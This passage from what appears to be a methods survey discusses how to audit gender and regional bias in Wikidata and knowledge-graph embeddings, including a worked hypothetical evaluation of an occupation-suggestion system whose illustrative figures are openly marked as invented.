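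In a close reading, a person examines the triples behind a score. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* reports a manual check of the entries for people in an archive of LGBTQ religious leaders. Only 18.4% of those not listed as allies had an explicit queer identity in the gender or sexual orientation field. But 35.9% of all the entries contained a hint of involvement in a queer community, such as a same-sex spouse or the occupation "LGBT rights activist". A count of the two fields would miss these hints, although an embedding can learn from them.

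Interviews can help to explain why information is missing. In TechInformed's *Lydia Pintscher, portfolio lead, Wikidata*, Pintscher attributes Wikidata's remaining gender bias to who contributes and what is documented. No vector score can distinguish between these causes, but editors could say whether they looked for a woman's occupation and found no source, or never looked.

Such a study could use two earlier ones as models. Zhang, Houtti and colleagues, in *An Exploration of Wikidata Contributors’ Motivations*, interviewed 15 contributors and grouped their answers by theme. Sinha, Acker and Li (2025), in *Data Work in Memory Institutions*, interviewed 15 professionals from 12 libraries, archives and museums that supply data to Wikidata, take data from it, or do both. Neither study was about bias, but an interviewer could ask the same kinds of people which fields they leave empty and what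 they do when sources disagree about someone's gender.

*Do you care about my gender?* combined several of these methods on Wikidata itself. It examined how Wikidata classifies genders, counted the values, and analysed ten years of editors' posts on discussion pages. The discussions helped explain the counts by showing that the wish to add data quickly had outweighed concerns about errors.

### Documenting contributors and gaps

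Kraft and Usbeck want every knowledge graph to come with a description of its sources, its known gaps and the backgrounds of its contributors, and every embedding with a statement of its intended use and limits. They also ask for a contact address for complaints. *FactNet* (2026), a large new graph, partly meets these requests by reporting that 77% of the people with a gender value are male and 22% female, and that 52% of the entries with coordinates are in Europe or North America.

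Documentation of the people involved is rarer, at least in a neighbouring field. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read 30 papers that introduced well-known tests for language models. Of the 29 tests that used human annotators, 17 had no demographic information about the annotators, and none had their age, gender or ethnicity. They also used Wikidata to look up the people and places mentioned in 20 of the tests, and found mostly men and Western locations. Because so few papers described their annotators, Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the annotators' backgrounds had caused the imbalance.

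### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team has built a system that uses dot-product TransE to suggest missing occupations to Wikidata editors. An editor opens an entry with no occupation, sees five suggestions, and accepts one if a source confirms it.

The team first identifies the harms. If the right occupation is in the top five suggestions less often for women, editors will add fewer true facts about women. Dev and colleagues would call this a quality-of-service harm that leads to erasure. A demeaning suggestion is a second harm, even if every editor rejects it.

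Next, the team compares women, men and people with any other recorded gender, and also women from different regions. Kronk found that women from outside Western Europe and North America are more under-represented in Wikidata than either women or non-Western people in general, which is a reason to compare women by region.

The team then reports how many people have no value for each attribute. In Kronk's data, only 38.3% of people had a citizenship recorded, so any result by region leaves out about six in ten. Ethnicity is recorded so rarely that the team does not compare results by it.

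For the baseline, the team counts the women in each occupation. It then trains the embedding ten times from different random numbers, each time hiding all the occupations of a different tenth of the people, so that everyone is tested once. From each run it takes the update-based score of every occupation. Over all ten runs together, it calculates how often the right occupation was in the top five for each group, which is the comparison that equal opportunity requires. In this table the shares of women are Kronk's and the other figures are invented:

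| Occupation | Women among holders | Runs in which the score leans male | Right job in top five, men | Right job in top five, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 11.2% | 10 of 10 | 80% | 68% |
| Opera singer | 50.2% | 6 of 10 | 74% | 73% |
| Nurse | 81.4% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 78% |
| Catholic priest | 0.0% | 10 of 10 | 85% | too few to test |

The male score for "physicist" is expected given the counts, and does not show that the embedding has added any bias. The 12-point gap is more serious, and its margin of error would be about 3 points with 8,000 men and 1,000 women. "Nurse" has a gap in the other direction, so the system performs worse for male nurses. The result for "opera singer" needs no action.

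The team flags every gap of at least 5 points that exceeds its margin of error, and every occupation whose score contradicts the counts in nine or more runs. The second rule would flag about 11 occupations in 1,000 even if the scores were random noise, which is one reason to have people review the flagged occupations. The team also flags any suggestion that could be demeaning, such as "prostitute" for a woman whose entry gives no evidence of it.

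People from the groups concerned then judge whether each flagged association is a known stereotype and how much harm it would do as a suggestion. The team mixes in some unflagged cases to keep raters from assuming that every case is a problem and to find out what the measures missed. Meanwhile, someone reads a sample of the entries behind each gap to look for possible causes, such as the female physicists' entries containing fewer facts.

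Finally, the team tests how the suggestions affect editors. It gives them entries without an occupation and shows suggestions for a random half of the entries. Suppose that without suggestions, editors find the right occupation for 30% of both men and women. With suggestions, they find it for 60% of men and 50% of women. The suggestions greatly improve women's entries, but they also create a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women.

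The team should have decided in advance what to do with such results, for example:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains and the gap is under 5 points | Release the system |
| The gap disappears among entries with equally many facts | Release it, and ask editors to improve the thin entries first |
| The gap remains among equally detailed entries | Withhold suggestions for the affected occupations and retrain |
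| Most raters from the group find a suggestion demeaning | Never suggest it, but let editors enter it with a source |
| The margin of error is too wide to tell | Give no verdict for that group, and read its entries by hand |

The 5-point limit is a value judgement, and the people affected should have a say in it. A team could reasonably release the system despite a 10-point gap, because withholding it would leave more women without an occupation. The team would then have to disclose the gap and keep working to reduce it.

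If the system also used people's names, the team could add a test like the one in *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models* (2024), which gave a model only a first name and asked it to choose among 50 occupations held mostly by men or mostly by women. The right answer can't be determined from the name alone, so a consistent preference would show that the model relies on stereotypes.

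### Cost, disagreement and the loss of a single score

The calculations are cheap. Kronk's audit of 6.5 million people took about eight minutes on an ordinary computer. Ten training runs on all of Wikidata would cost far more than that, though much less than building the system. If 15 people each judged 40 cases at a minute per case, the ratings would take ten hours and cost about $110 at the rate of about $11 an hour that Mehrabi and colleagues paid. Finding raters from small groups, translating and interviewing would be the expensive part. A team with little money could skip the interviews, but it should still compare men's and women's results and read the entries.

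Ratings are also subjective. Agreement among the crowdworkers who rated ConceptNet statements was only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better questions help. When Kraft and colleagues found that new annotators struggled with a long list of labels, they turned it into guiding questions, and agreement in the main study was 0.78. Some disagreement will remain because people differ about what is offensive, and an average can hide this. If women find a suggestion insulting and men do not, the team should report both results. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that participants use rating scales differently, so a 4 from one person may not be worse than a 3 from another.

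Systems are harder to compare on several measures than on a single score, and a developer can advertise whichever result looks best. Publishing the full list of measures before the test would prevent that. Systems can still be compared on each harm separately, for instance by the gap in correct suggestions. If the measures were averaged into one score, a system could offset demeaning suggestions with slightly higher accuracy.

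Finally, the measures may conflict. When Mehrabi and colleagues filtered COMeT's training data, the variance among religious terms rose from 69 to 104 when measured by sentiment but fell from 108 to 97 when measured by regard. The filter had therefore made the treatment of religions less equal by sentiment and more equal by regard. With only about a dozen terms, a few changed statements could account for either result, so averaging the two would be pointless. It would be better to read the statements whose labels changed. In the Wikidata example, the team would give most weight to the trial with editors, because it measures the harm the team set out to prevent. A male score for "physicist" would matter much less if editors added the right occupation equally often for women and men.
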